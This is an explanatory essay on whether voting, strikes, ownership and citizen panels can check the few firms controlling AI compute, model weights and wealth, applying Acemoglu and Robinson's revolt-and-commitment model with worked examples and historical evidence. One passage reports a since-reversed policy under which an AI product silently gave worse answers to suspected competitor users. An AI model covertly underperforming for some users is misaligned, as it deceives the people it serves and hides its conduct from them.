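# Whether broad participation can check concentrated control of AI compute and models

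## What is concentrated, and what would count as a check

A small number of companies control the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Five developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX) probably have more computing capacity than any others, and the machines they depend on belong to not many more firms than that. Founders and investors direct these companies, and governments decide where the chips may go and which laws apply. Together these owners, executives, investors and officials form what political scientists call an elite, a small group that controls decisive economic or political resources.

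The elite's decisions affect far more people than those who make them. These people use AI at work or lose work to it, pay taxes and electricity bills, and in many countries vote. Broad participation means that large numbers of them take part in decisions, whether by voting, organising, striking, owning shares or sitting on a citizen panel. Whether it can constrain the elite depends on what the elite holds and what counts as a constraint.

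### Compute, weights and wealth

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. Companies rarely publish how much of it they own, so the figures are estimates. The research organisation Epoch AI combines company disclosures with analysts' reports. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone owns about a quarter. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, though that figure excludes smuggled chips and the capacity they rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that the five American companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, so ownership is becoming more concentrated.

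Governments own little AI compute. Nvidia, the leading chip maker, calls projects supported by governments outside the United States "sovereign AI". These made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of them, according to Epoch AI. Governments exercise power over compute mainly through law. American export controls, for example, limit what Nvidia may sell in China.

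AI developers don't always own the compute they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five developers had available in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Developer | Compute in use, millions of H100 equivalents (90% range) | Main owners of the hardware |
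|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX, its parent |

The ranges are wide, and the order of the first two could easily be reversed. Ownership of compute is highly concentrated, and its use is somewhat less so. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the combined share used by these five developers at probably under half of the world's operational AI compute. The rest goes to smaller developers, to systems that select advertisements and posts, and to work in fields such as biology and robotics.

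Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell hosted access, where customers send requests to the provider's servers and get back answers. Some other developers, including DeepSeek in China, publish theirs as open weights. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two arrangements. Hosted access spares customers the cost of running machines, but they may be unable to adapt the weights, have limited control over updates and depend on the provider's continued permission. Open weights remove that dependence, but users are then limited by their compute and engineering skill, which favours those who already have both.

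Weights are probably the hardest of the three for a few to keep to themselves. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, and a copy of the weights, unlike a data centre, costs almost nothing to move. But open models are still behind, and anyone with a free copy still needs chips to run it.

AI-generated wealth consists of the profits, share values and other returns from owning AI systems and the compute they need. Much of this wealth is still only expected. Anthropic reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times its revenue a year earlier, and its stock market offering would value it at about $1.4 trillion at the top of the price range. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* calculates that after the offering Amazon will hold about 14.7% of the company and Alphabet,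 Google's parent, about 13.7%. Both also earn money by renting compute to Anthropic.

Control of one of the three tends to bring control of the others. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how access to compute allows a firm to train better models, which attract customers, whose revenue pays for the next generation of infrastructure. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it used the new revenue to contract for more capacity. One of those contracts, worth up to $15 billion a year, was for a data centre belonging to its competitor xAI, now SpaceXAI. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing. An owner of compute benefits from such contracts whichever company's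 model wins, as long as that company has to rent.

Entering this circuit takes enormous capital. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five companies expect to make up to $828 billion in capital investments in 2026: $220 billion by Amazon, up to $205 billion by Alphabet, about $170 billion by Microsoft, up to $145 billion by Meta and up to $88 billion by SpaceX. No university has that kind of money, and few governments could find it. In a deliberately naive illustration, Epoch AI supposes that the two leading developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow their stock a third faster each year than the world does. They would double their share in two and a half years and use about 80% within five. This is not a forecast, because such growth would require investment that only a much larger economy could sustain.

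### Wider use, wider building, wider control

Many people who worry about concentrated control of AI call for "democratising AI", but they mean different things by it. *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes four meanings: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits and its governance. The paper's summary treats the first three as forms of access and the fourth as the weighing of access against other needs and values.

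Sharing profits widely does not in itself check control, because a right to income from an asset is separate from a right to decide what happens to it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon's 1.92 billion Class N shares in Anthropic give it a portion of the returns but no vote, while a single share held by a founders' company will carry 50.1% of the votes. If Amazon can own so much of a company without a vote, a citizen with a small dividend should not expect one. The remaining meanings of broad participation, which should be kept separate, are wider use, wider ability to build, and wider control.

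Epoch AI estimates that around one billion people use OpenAI's products, which is about as wide as the use of any new technology gets. OpenAI decides which model answers them, when that model changes, what it refuses to do and what a subscription costs. In 2025 it also divided its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research, including the training of new models, and that division shapes what people will be using next year. Users can type anything they like into the chatbot, but they have no vote on any of these decisions.

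Users can leave, and a company that lost most of them would notice, but the threat is weaker than their number suggests. When a free user leaves, the company loses some future revenue but also saves the money it spent serving them. Departures would hurt the company only if many users left at once, which takes organisation that strangers lack. Leaving is also hardest for the people with the most at stake. Sharp and colleagues expect people with few other resources to rely most heavily on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user with some autonomy), and so to suffer most from a poor or interrupted service.

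Wider ability to build goes further, because someone who can train or adapt a model depends less on any one provider, and a researcher with enough compute can test what companies claim about their systems. For this reason, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, calls for a "research commons", an open institution with large-scale compute and public and philanthropic money. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest private laboratories. The ability to build also contributes to control, because good alternatives make users' threats to leave a provider more believable. But it gives nobody a say in what OpenAI or Google does with the systems that most people still use.

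The word "democratic" ordinarily suggests wider control. The Carnegie Council (2024) describes the democratisation of AI governance as distributing influence over decisions to a broader community, including the people the decisions affect. But "influence" is broad enough to include both a law that forbids a product and an online survey that the company may ignore.

### Three tests

A check is the power to stop or reverse a decision of those in control, or to make it costly for them. A company that asks the public for its opinion has not submitted to a check, however sincerely it asks. Three questions tell the two apart:

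1. Can the many learn of the decision, in time to do something about it?
2. Can they impose a cost or a reversal?
3. Can the controller abolish their power to do so?

A full check requires the answers to the three questions to be yes, yes and no, but in practice the answers come in degrees. In 2026, for example, researchers objected to an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse responses to people who appeared to be using it to train competing systems. They objected that the company was altering the model's behaviour without telling its users, and Anthropic reversed course.

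This looks like a success on the second test, because critics hurt Anthropic's reputation and got the policy reversed. It does less well on the first, because users who received a degraded answer could not tell, and critics could object only once the policy was known. On the third, Anthropic could not take away its critics' freedom to complain, but it can largely decide how much to tell them about its next such policy. Konwinski's case does not depend on the policy having been bad. He objects that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make", and the reversal did not change that assumption.

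Investors do better on the same tests. On 30 October 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index heavy with technology firms, lost more than $1 trillion in market value. The spending plans described above contributed to the loss, as did a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel. Shareholders had learned of the plans from financial disclosures, and they imposed a financial cost on the companies within a day. This pressure may continue, since five of the largest technology companies spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, and most of them had to draw on reserves or raise money. Investors can therefore check those who control AI by withdrawing capital, but they want returns and may not object to the same things as workers or voters.

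The third test is the hardest to apply, because a controller can make a power useless without formally removing it. For example, an employer who automates the jobs of workers who might strike leaves their right to strike intact but makes it ineffective. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs list what has given ordinary people leverage over the powerful in the past: the value of their labour, their influence in markets, their service in armed forces and the need for their cooperation in government. AI could weaken each of these. Stead and Hobbs define the danger as a concentration of power that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse, which would mean every check had failed the third test. Their framework is for sorting risks, and it leaves open how likely that outcome is.

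Marciniak, who writes about fundamental rights in the European Union, argues that the risk is greatest when people need a service, cannot easily replace its provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and have no effective means of review. Size alone is therefore not enough to judge the risk, since a large company might meet none of these conditions.

The public has four main ways to impose consequences. People can vote and, through law, require companies to disclose, pay or stop. They can withdraw work or money as employees, customers or savers. They can own part of the assets, directly or through a public fund, though this gives them control only if the shares carry votes. Or they can hold a formal say inside the institution, such as a board seat or a citizen panel with binding powers. These routes differ most on the third test. A company can quickly dissolve an advisory panel it created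 but cannot repeal a statute, although it may lobby against one or move out of its reach.

The problem is much older than AI. Monarchs, landowners and officers have also held most of what mattered in their countries. Some gave the vote to people who could then tax them, while others sent in troops. Economists and political scientists who study democratisation, the passage from rule by a few to government that answers to a broad electorate, have spent decades asking what separates the two groups. They have also had to face the third test, by asking why anyone should believe a concession that the ruler can take back next year. Because they study states rather than companies, their findings can suggest hypotheses about AI but cannot prove them.

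## Why ruling groups have shared power: the threat of revolt and the problem of broken promises

Many rich elites have given the vote to a poor majority even though they could expect that majority to tax them. The best-known explanation comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. Their paper *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites gave up power because they feared revolution and because the poor would not have believed any smaller concession. Their book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) develops the argument into a general theory. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) cited this line of work when it awarded them and Simon Johnson the economics prize.

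### When a revolt pays

The simplest version of the theory has two groups. The rich make up a share *d* of the population and receive a share *h* of all income. Everyone else is poor. If the poor revolt, they take over the whole economy and the rich are left with nothing, but the upheaval permanently destroys a share *m* of what the economy can produce. (The book writes these quantities as δ, θ and μ. In the 2000 article μ stands for the share that survives a revolt, which is a trap for anyone comparing the two.)

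If average income is 1 and nothing changes, the poor divide 1 − *h* among 1 − *d* people, so each has (1 − *h*)/(1 − *d*). After a revolt they divide 1 − *m* among the same number of people, so each has (1 − *m*)/(1 − *d*). The denominators are the same, so the poor gain from a revolt exactly when *h* is greater than *m*, meaning that the rich now take a larger share of income than a revolt would destroy. Poverty alone gives the poor no reason to revolt, because in a country where everyone is equally poor they have nothing to seize.

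This calculation assumes that a revolt always succeeds and that the poor act as one, but each of them would rather stay at home while others take the risk. The 2000 article deals with this by supposing that rebels can deny a share of the spoils to anyone who did not take part. It sets aside the further problem that people may stay at home because they expect everyone else to. The book allows for such difficulties indirectly. In most periods the poor cannot organise, so the model sets *m* at 1, meaning that a revolt would leave them nothing. Occasionally a harvest failure, a depression or the end of a war makes it easier to organise, and *m* falls. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) adds that people give up less by revolting during a recession.

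The threat therefore comes and goes, and this makes the elite's promises hard to believe.

### Why the poor do not believe the promise

An elite facing revolt would rather pay the poor than hand over power to them. Payment works if the elite sets the tax that funds it before the poor decide whether to revolt, because the elite can offer just enough to prevent one. But if the poor must decide first and choose not to revolt, the elite can then set the tax to zero. The poor foresee this, so they revolt. This is called a commitment problem, because people don't believe a promise made under pressure if whoever made it can break it once the pressure ends.

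Real crises fall between these two cases. An elite can pay while the crowd is in the street, but the poor also care about later years. In the full model, a threat of revolt arises in any period with probability *q*. The elite pays in those periods and stops in the others, whatever it promised, so the poor can count only on payments made under future threats.

Acemoglu and Robinson's book gives the Russian revolution of 1905 as an example. Tsar Nicholas II answered the uprisings with concessions, including an elected assembly, the Duma. The Duma was too weak to make him keep the others, and he went back on his concessions once the danger had passed.

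Giving everyone the vote solves the problem of broken promises because it changes who sets the tax. After the reform, the deciding voter is poor, even in years when there is little threat of revolt. The elite pays more this way than it would through occasional transfers, and it agrees only because the poor would reject those transfers.

The argument implies that frequent threats of revolt make democracy less likely. If the poor are organised well enough to threaten the elite in most periods, they can expect regular payments, and the elite can keep its power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany's rulers built a welfare state and kept control, even though the country had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century. All German men over 25 could vote after 1870, but landlords controlled voting in the countryside and parliament could not appoint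 ministers. Britain and France, where workers were less organised, gave more people the vote.

Transfers of property can work differently from transfers of income. South Korea redistributed half of its agricultural land in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter of its land between 1949 and 1953, both because they feared communism. In the 2000 article's account, the poor could then build up wealth of their own, so inequality stopped growing and later threats became easier to buy off. Both remained undemocratic for decades. Even a generous and lasting distribution of assets can therefore substitute for sharing political power.

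### A worked example

The numbers below follow from the book's equations. (Acemoglu and Robinson (2018), in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*, later corrected the 2000 article.)

Suppose the rich are 10% of the population (*d* = 0.1) and receive 60% of income (*h* = 0.6), and a revolt would destroy half of the economy (*m* = 0.5). If average income is 1, each rich person has 6 and each poor person has 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. A revolt would give each poor person 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so the poor have a reason to revolt.

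The elite can offer to tax all incomes and divide the proceeds equally. Taxation wastes some income, in this example half the square of the tax rate. The poor would prefer a rate of about 56%, because above that they would lose more from the extra waste than they would gain from the extra revenue. At this rate each poor person has 0.60, which is more than they would get from revolt, so they would not revolt if they could rely on the tax.

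If the promise covered a single period, the poor would need to believe that the elite had at least a 72% chance of keeping it. A poor person now has an income of 0.44 and would get 0.56 by revolting, a gap of 0.111. The transfer would add about 0.154, and 0.111 divided by 0.154 is 0.72.

When the future matters too, the book replaces that chance with the expression 1 − β(1 − *q*), where β is the discount factor, the weight people give to income one period from now compared with income today. With β at 0.9, the expression reaches 0.72 only when *q* is about 0.69, so promises prevent revolt only if threats recur in at least about 69% of periods. If a crisis comes once in ten years, the best promise the poor can believe is worth as much to them as a steady income of 0.47, well below what revolt would bring.

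If a revolt destroyed 70% of the economy instead of 50%, it would leave each poor person with 0.33, less than the 0.44 they already have. The threat of revolt would disappear, even though inequality is unchanged and nobody is better off. In the last line of the table, the share of the rich is also higher.

| Share of income going to the rich (*h*) | Share a revolt destroys (*m*) | Poor person's income, no transfers | With the tax the poor prefer | After revolt | How often threats must recur for promises to suffice |
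|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 69% of periods |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.33 | No threat, so no promise needed |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 30% of periods |

A revolt can also be too attractive for reform to prevent. With *h* at 0.6, if a revolt would destroy less than about 46% of the economy, the poor would gain more from it than from full democracy, so extending the vote would not stop them. In this example, the elite can save itself by extending the vote only when *m* is between about 0.46 and 0.60. That range is narrow, and the theory gives no reason to think that most unequal societies fall inside it.

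### Votes or force

Elites can also use troops against a threat of revolt. *Democratization or repression?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) examines the choice between repression and sharing power. That choice is also central to the book, in which elites share power when repression would be worse for them than democracy. Elites in El Salvador conceded after years of mass repression, while those in Cuba and Nicaragua fought to the end and lost everything.

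The example shows roughly how high that cost has to be. If everyone votes, a rich person's income falls from 6 to about 3.07, a loss of 49% in every period from then on. Suppose that force always works, and that the elite pays for it only in periods when the poor threaten to revolt. If threats arise in half of all periods, the elite does better by repressing unless each episode costs it more than about 89% of that period's income. Rarer threats make the elite's promises worthless, but they also make repression cheaper in the long run. If threats arise in one period in five, the elite does better by repressing even if each episode costs it a whole period's income.

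With these numbers, an elite would almost always choose force. It would share power only if repression could fail or if the damage lasted well beyond the crisis. Both happen, since soldiers may refuse to fire and a ruined city takes years to recover. But whether elites extend the vote depends on what they lose by using force at least as much as on the anger of the poor. Anything that reduces those losses or makes repression more reliable therefore weakens the conclusion that they will extend it.

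### The historical record

Acemoglu and Robinson's most detailed evidence comes from Britain. After repeated riots between 1811 and 1830, the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced electoral reform in 1831, telling Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Several attempts in the 1850s to give the vote to better-off workers failed because most of the House of Commons saw no need. In 1867, after a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, Parliament expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

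Redistribution followed. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (complete equality) to 1, fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, though the growing number of skilled workers also contributed.

The failed bills of the 1850s are better evidence than Grey's speech. Grey had to persuade nervous landowners, so he had good reason to exaggerate the danger of revolution. The reform he passed in 1832 also fits the model badly. It brought the electorate to 813,000 in a country of almost 24 million people. In the simple model, a reform that leaves the poor a minority of voters does not commit the elite to anything. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that adding a middle class to the model would allow the vote to spread in stages.

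France's history casts doubt on another assumption, that an elite cannot take the vote back. The country adopted universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but in 1850 the legislature took the vote away from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power the next year. Acemoglu and Robinson allow for such reversals in their 2001 article. In their model, democracy taxes the rich, which gives them a reason to stage a coup, and highly unequal countries may swing back and forth between democracy and elite rule. A right to vote is harder to withdraw than a promised payment, but it doesn't fully pass the test of whether the controller can abolish it.

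*Workers of the World, Unite!* (Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, 2014) tests the theory on suffrage reform in Europe between 1820 and 1938. Comparing unrest and reform within one country proves little, because a debate about reform can itself cause unrest. The paper instead measures the threat of revolt by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which one country's reform debate is unlikely to have caused. It finds that revolutions abroad made reform at home more likely. This is good evidence for the theory, though news of a revolution can spread ideas about rights as well as fear.

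Aidt and Raphaël Franck looked more closely at the British case in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). In the Swing riots of 1830–31, English farm labourers broke the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the results of the 1831 election, in which about 344,000 people could vote. Pro-reform candidates won a larger share of the seats in constituencies with more riots nearby. The study measures how people who already had political power reacted to violence they saw for themselves, which is the hardest step in the theory to observe. It doesn't show whether those voters expected a revolution or just wanted the disorder to end.

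The theory works less well as a general account of democratisation. In *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined each transition to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict over distribution between elites and the masses in just over half. In many of the others, pressure from below played little part, and the elite had other reasons to change the system. Daniel Treisman examined democratisations since 1800 in *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) and concluded that deliberate choice by those in power, for any reason, could explain at most about a third of them. In the rest, rulers lost control through errors. They called elections they expected to win, started wars they lost, or began limited reforms they could not contain.

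These findings are compatible. Fear of revolt seems to have moved European elites in the century when workers first organised, and it still matters in some transitions, but many countries became democratic without it. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, look for the causes of British reform within the elite itself. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that public anger is either necessary or sufficient for an elite to share power.

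### Applying the model to AI

Many of the countries where AI companies operate already let all adults vote, so the question there is whether those in control will keep accepting what voters decide. Acemoglu and Robinson count strikes and demonstrations among the threats that force concessions, with revolution as the extreme case. The closest equivalent to seizing the economy in a revolution would be a government taking over AI companies under public pressure. It is unclear whether the public would gain much from that.

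Several features of AI suggest that it would not. A government that seized a data centre would have the chips, but the model weights might be encrypted or stored elsewhere, the engineers might leave, and the supply of new chips might stop. Much of the wealth is in share prices, which depend on the profits investors expect, and much of that value would vanish on the day of the seizure. For most of the world's people, the hardware is also in another country. All of this raises *m*, the share of the prize that a revolt would destroy.

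Owners can raise *m* further. A company might design its systems to stop working in unauthorised hands, and could justify this on security grounds because the same design protects the weights from thieves and foreign spies. But the design could also weaken the public's bargaining position. In the table, the threat of revolt disappears without any concession when *m* rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

Other developments lower *m*. A seized copy of open weights works as well as the original. If AI systems learn to run data centres with little human help, a new owner will depend less on the old staff. Nobody has estimated *m* for an AI company, and it may differ greatly between the chips, the weights and the business built on them.

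AI may also raise *h*. If the owners of compute and models receive more of what the economy produces and workers receive less, the poor would gain more and lose less by revolting. With *m* at 0.7, there was no threat of revolt when the rich received 60% of income, but there is one when they receive 80% (last line of the table). The rich would also lose more by conceding, so they would be more tempted to use force.

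Finally, AI may make repression easier. Rulers can use facial recognition cameras and software that scans messages to find the organisers of a protest before it grows. If AI also helps rulers forecast elections and unrest, rulers may make fewer of the errors that Treisman found behind many transitions. Protesters can use AI to organise too, but they won't have the same data.

These developments have opposing effects on the threat of revolt. A population might have stronger reasons to revolt than ever but little to gain from what it could seize and no chance of success, so its anger would not be evidence of power.

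### Carvalho's argument: an elite that no longer needs the many

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) applies the theory to AI most fully. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, starts from the explanation in Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 article that European elites shared wealth and power because unrest endangered them personally and disrupted industrial production. He thinks AI could remove both reasons.

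The disruption mattered because owners needed workers. Carvalho describes a mutual dependence between financial capital, skills and labour that has lasted throughout history. Even a feudal lord needed others to grow his food, and a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith to run his estate. Industrial owners needed a healthy and educated workforce, which gave them a selfish reason to support public schools and hospitals. If AI and robots can do both the mental and the physical work, owners no longer have that reason.

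Carvalho illustrates this with a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. An AI system receives $100,000 and has to research, manufacture and sell a new product, with little help. The main person still involved is the owner of the $100,000. Carvalho then imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots, which grow the family's food and run its household. The family no longer needs workers or customers.

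An elite in this position could ignore a strike. It would also have no material interest in funding a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that many people propose as the answer to mass unemployment. A promise to fund one would also face the commitment problem. Owners might make that promise while they still need public consent to build data centres, but like the Tsar, they could break it once they no longer needed that consent.

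Carvalho's second argument concerns repression. He cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduce unrest. His further claim that AI could produce virtual worlds absorbing enough to keep people out of politics altogether is much more speculative.

Carvalho calls the whole scenario a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to deserve attention, and he accepts that AI could instead bring abundance and freedom. His argument about replacing workers is weaker than his argument about cheaper repression. In the formal model, the elite makes concessions because the poor could take everything, and its need for their labour plays no part. Replacing workers makes a strike harmless, but it also leaves millions of people with little to lose, which makes a revolt more likely in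 the model. Carvalho's conclusion that the threat fades therefore rests mainly on cheaper repression. He has some evidence for that from one country, where the state was already strong and citizens could not vote it out.

The argument about labour still matters because most of the pressure ordinary people exert on an elite stops far short of revolution. Acemoglu now puts more weight on workers as partners than as a danger. Interviewed for *Retooling to help democracy revive* (Dizikes, 2026), he says that the industrial age "created the tools for shared prosperity around which democracy organized", and that supporters of democracy need the working classes in their coalition. If workers lose their place in production, they have less to offer that coalition and also pose less of a threat to the elite.

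More competition between AI companies would not remove this problem. Carvalho expects that if advanced AI became cheap, leading model developers would lose much of their market power. But companies selling applications built on those models could still grow very large and politically powerful, and owners of capital in general could still replace workers. He therefore wants countries to strengthen their democratic institutions now, before the winners are known and can defend their position.

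In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor insist on votes during the crisis because they know their leverage will not last. If the public's leverage over those who control AI is also temporary, the time to ask for lasting control is while companies still need workers, customers and permits. People who accept a payment instead would have to trust the company to keep paying after it no longer needed them.

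## How inequality changes the stakes on both sides

In a very unequal country, the poor majority has more to gain from taking political control, which strengthens the demand for democracy. The rich also have more to lose, which makes them readier to resist democracy by force. Researchers disagree about which effect is stronger.

### The tax a poor majority would choose

The size of both effects depends on how heavily a majority would tax the rich if it could. *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) gave what became the standard answer. In its model, people vote on a single tax rate and the government shares out the revenue equally. The decisive voter is the one with the median income. A few very high incomes pull up the mean, so this voter usually earns less than the mean and gains from some redistribution. The further their income falls below the mean, the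 more tax they want. They don't want to tax everything away, because people choose to work less when they keep less of what they earn.

The revolt model uses a simpler version of the same idea, in which a tax at rate *t* wastes *t*²/2 of income. If average income is 1, a poor person with income *y* ends up with:

(1 − *t*)*y* + *t* − *t*²/2

For each unit the tax rises, this person pays *y* more and gets back 1 − *t*. They want it to rise until the two are equal, at *t* = 1 − *y*. The majority's preferred tax is therefore one minus the ratio of a poor person's income to mean income.

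The table applies this to a country where the rich are 10% of the population.

| Share of income going to the rich | Tax the poor prefer | Poor person's income, before and after | Rich person's income, before and after | Loss to the rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 0.78 → 0.80 | 3.00 → 2.53 | 16% |
| 60% | 56% | 0.44 → 0.60 | 6.00 → 3.07 | 49% |
| 80% | 78% | 0.22 → 0.52 | 8.00 → 2.25 | 72% |

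When the share of the rich rises from 60% to 80%, a poor person's gain from majority rule roughly doubles, and so does a rich person's loss. In the most equal of the three cases, the poor would gain so little that few would risk a beating for it.

### Two predictions about democracy

The political scientist Carles Boix, in *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), gives more weight to the fears of the rich, arguing that equality favours democracy because the rich will accept majority rule when it costs them little. Haggard and Kaufman's *Inequality and Regime Change* explains that he also expects the rich to resist democracy less when they can easily move their assets.

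Acemoglu and Robinson agree that high inequality leads to repression, but add that the poor in a fairly equal country have little reason to demand the vote. They therefore predict an inverted U, with democracy most likely to arrive at moderate levels of inequality.

The figures in the table fit an inverted U under some assumptions. Suppose that a revolt would destroy 55% of the economy, that threats are too rare for the poor to trust promises from the rich, and that ruling by force would cost the rich 60% of their income while it lasted. If the rich receive 30% of income, a revolt would destroy more than the rich have, so the poor do not threaten one. At 60%, the poor have a reason to revolt, and the rich concede democracy because it costs them less than force. At 80%, democracy would cost the rich 72% of their income, which is more than force would, so they use force.

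Boix would expect the first of these countries to be the most likely to democratise, since the rich there would lose only 16%. So the theories differ mainly on fairly equal dictatorships. Both predict that the rich will support coups more often in very unequal democracies.

### Evidence from many countries

Boix found some support for his theory. Between 1850 and 1980, countries where families owned more of the farmland were more likely to become democracies and to stay democratic. His results for income inequality between 1950 and 1990 were weaker and changed with the statistical model.

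In *Inequality and Democracy* (2009), Christian Houle tested separately whether inequality affects the arrival of democracy and its survival. He measured inequality by the share of manufacturing income that goes to owners of capital, and covered the years from 1960 to 2000. He found that inequality had no overall effect on whether dictatorships became democracies. The chance of that change neither fell steadily as inequality rose, as Boix predicts, nor rose and then fell. But more unequal democracies were more likely to collapse into dictatorship. This makes sense if, under a dictatorship, inequality gives the poor more reason to demand democracy and the rich more reason to resist it, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Once the poor have the vote, inequality mainly gives the rich a reason to take it back.

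Haggard and Kaufman sorted the transitions to democracy from 1980 to 2000 by inequality. Depending on the measure, between 29% and 34% were in the most unequal third of developing countries, where both theories predict repression. Pressure from below over distribution contributed to most of these, including Brazil's in 1985. We therefore cannot predict from inequality alone whether an elite will give way.

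Their study also complicates Houle's finding about survival, because an unequal democracy can fail in ways other than a coup by property owners who fear redistribution. Fewer than a third of democratic collapses in those years came from a conflict between elites and the masses. Many came from conflicts within the elite, often between factions of the army, and in several countries the leader who ended democracy promised the poor more redistribution.

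Elected leaders who erode democracy by weakening courts, legislatures and the press have since become a more common danger than coups. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, examined 23 episodes of such erosion in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020. In their simplest model, which uses only the Gini coefficient for income after taxes and transfers, the risk that a country's democracy is eroding in a given year is 4% for a country as equal as Sweden, 8.4% for one as unequal as the United States and 31% for one as unequal as South Africa. The share of wealth held by the richest 1% predicted erosion slightly better than any measure of income.

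This is a correlation, though Rau and Stokes found it in more than 100 versions of their model. Ansell and Samuels (2018), however, found no effect of inequality on the quality of democracy. Schechtl (2025) calls the research inconclusive, partly because most of it compares countries and looks at income, when the worry is about wealth. On balance, there is moderately strong evidence that inequality endangers existing democracies, but weak evidence that it determines when new ones appear.

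### Why majorities tax less than they could

If poor majorities voted as the formula predicts, democracy would shrink large fortunes. Scheve and Stasavage (2017), in *Wealth Inequality and Democracy*, tested this in 11 countries, mostly European, between 1900 and 2010. They compared the share of wealth owned by the richest 1% before and after countries introduced competitive elections, allowing up to 30 years for an effect to appear, and found no sign that democracy reduced it. In France, which became a stable democracy after 1870, the richest 1% owned 46% of wealth in 1810 and 60% in 1910.

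Land redistribution follows a similar pattern. According to figures from the political scientist Michael Albertus, cited by Scheve and Stasavage, Latin American dictatorships since 1930 have redistributed about 1% of all land per year, compared with 0.38% for democracies.

Britain's tax increases after it extended the vote also fell far short of what the formula predicts. In the two-group model, inequality as high as Britain's in 1901 would lead the majority to choose a tax of about 49%. In 1927, a year before women gained the vote on equal terms with men, taxes took less than half that share of national product. The predicted rate depends on the model's assumption about how much income a tax wastes, but the gap seems too large for that assumption to explain.

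American states fit the theory no better. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* tests it on data from 1979 to 1991 and reports little evidence that more unequal states redistribute more. *Inequality and the size of US state government* (2021) separates capital income from labor income and reports that states with more inequality in capital income have smaller governments. This matters for AI because the fortunes it creates come largely from owning shares.

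Scheve and Stasavage offer three reasons why majorities hold back. One is that voters choose between parties that differ on religion, nation and much else, whereas the formula assumes that they vote only on the tax. In nineteenth-century Europe, voters who might have agreed on free schooling fought over whether the church should provide it. Countries with a state religion had mostly settled that question, and they introduced compulsory primary education about 30 years earlier than the others.

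Voters also care whether a tax is fair, and they don't usually think being rich is enough to justify a higher rate. In the countries Scheve and Stasavage studied, governments raised the top rate of inheritance tax during the world wars, not as inequality grew. People argued during the wars that if the state conscripted young men, it should also conscript wealth. Voters were willing to tax the rich heavily to make up for a privilege the state had given them. Campaigners for a tax on AI wealth might therefore get further by arguing that the companies built their models from everyone's writing, or relied on public subsidies, than by pointing to the size of the fortunes.

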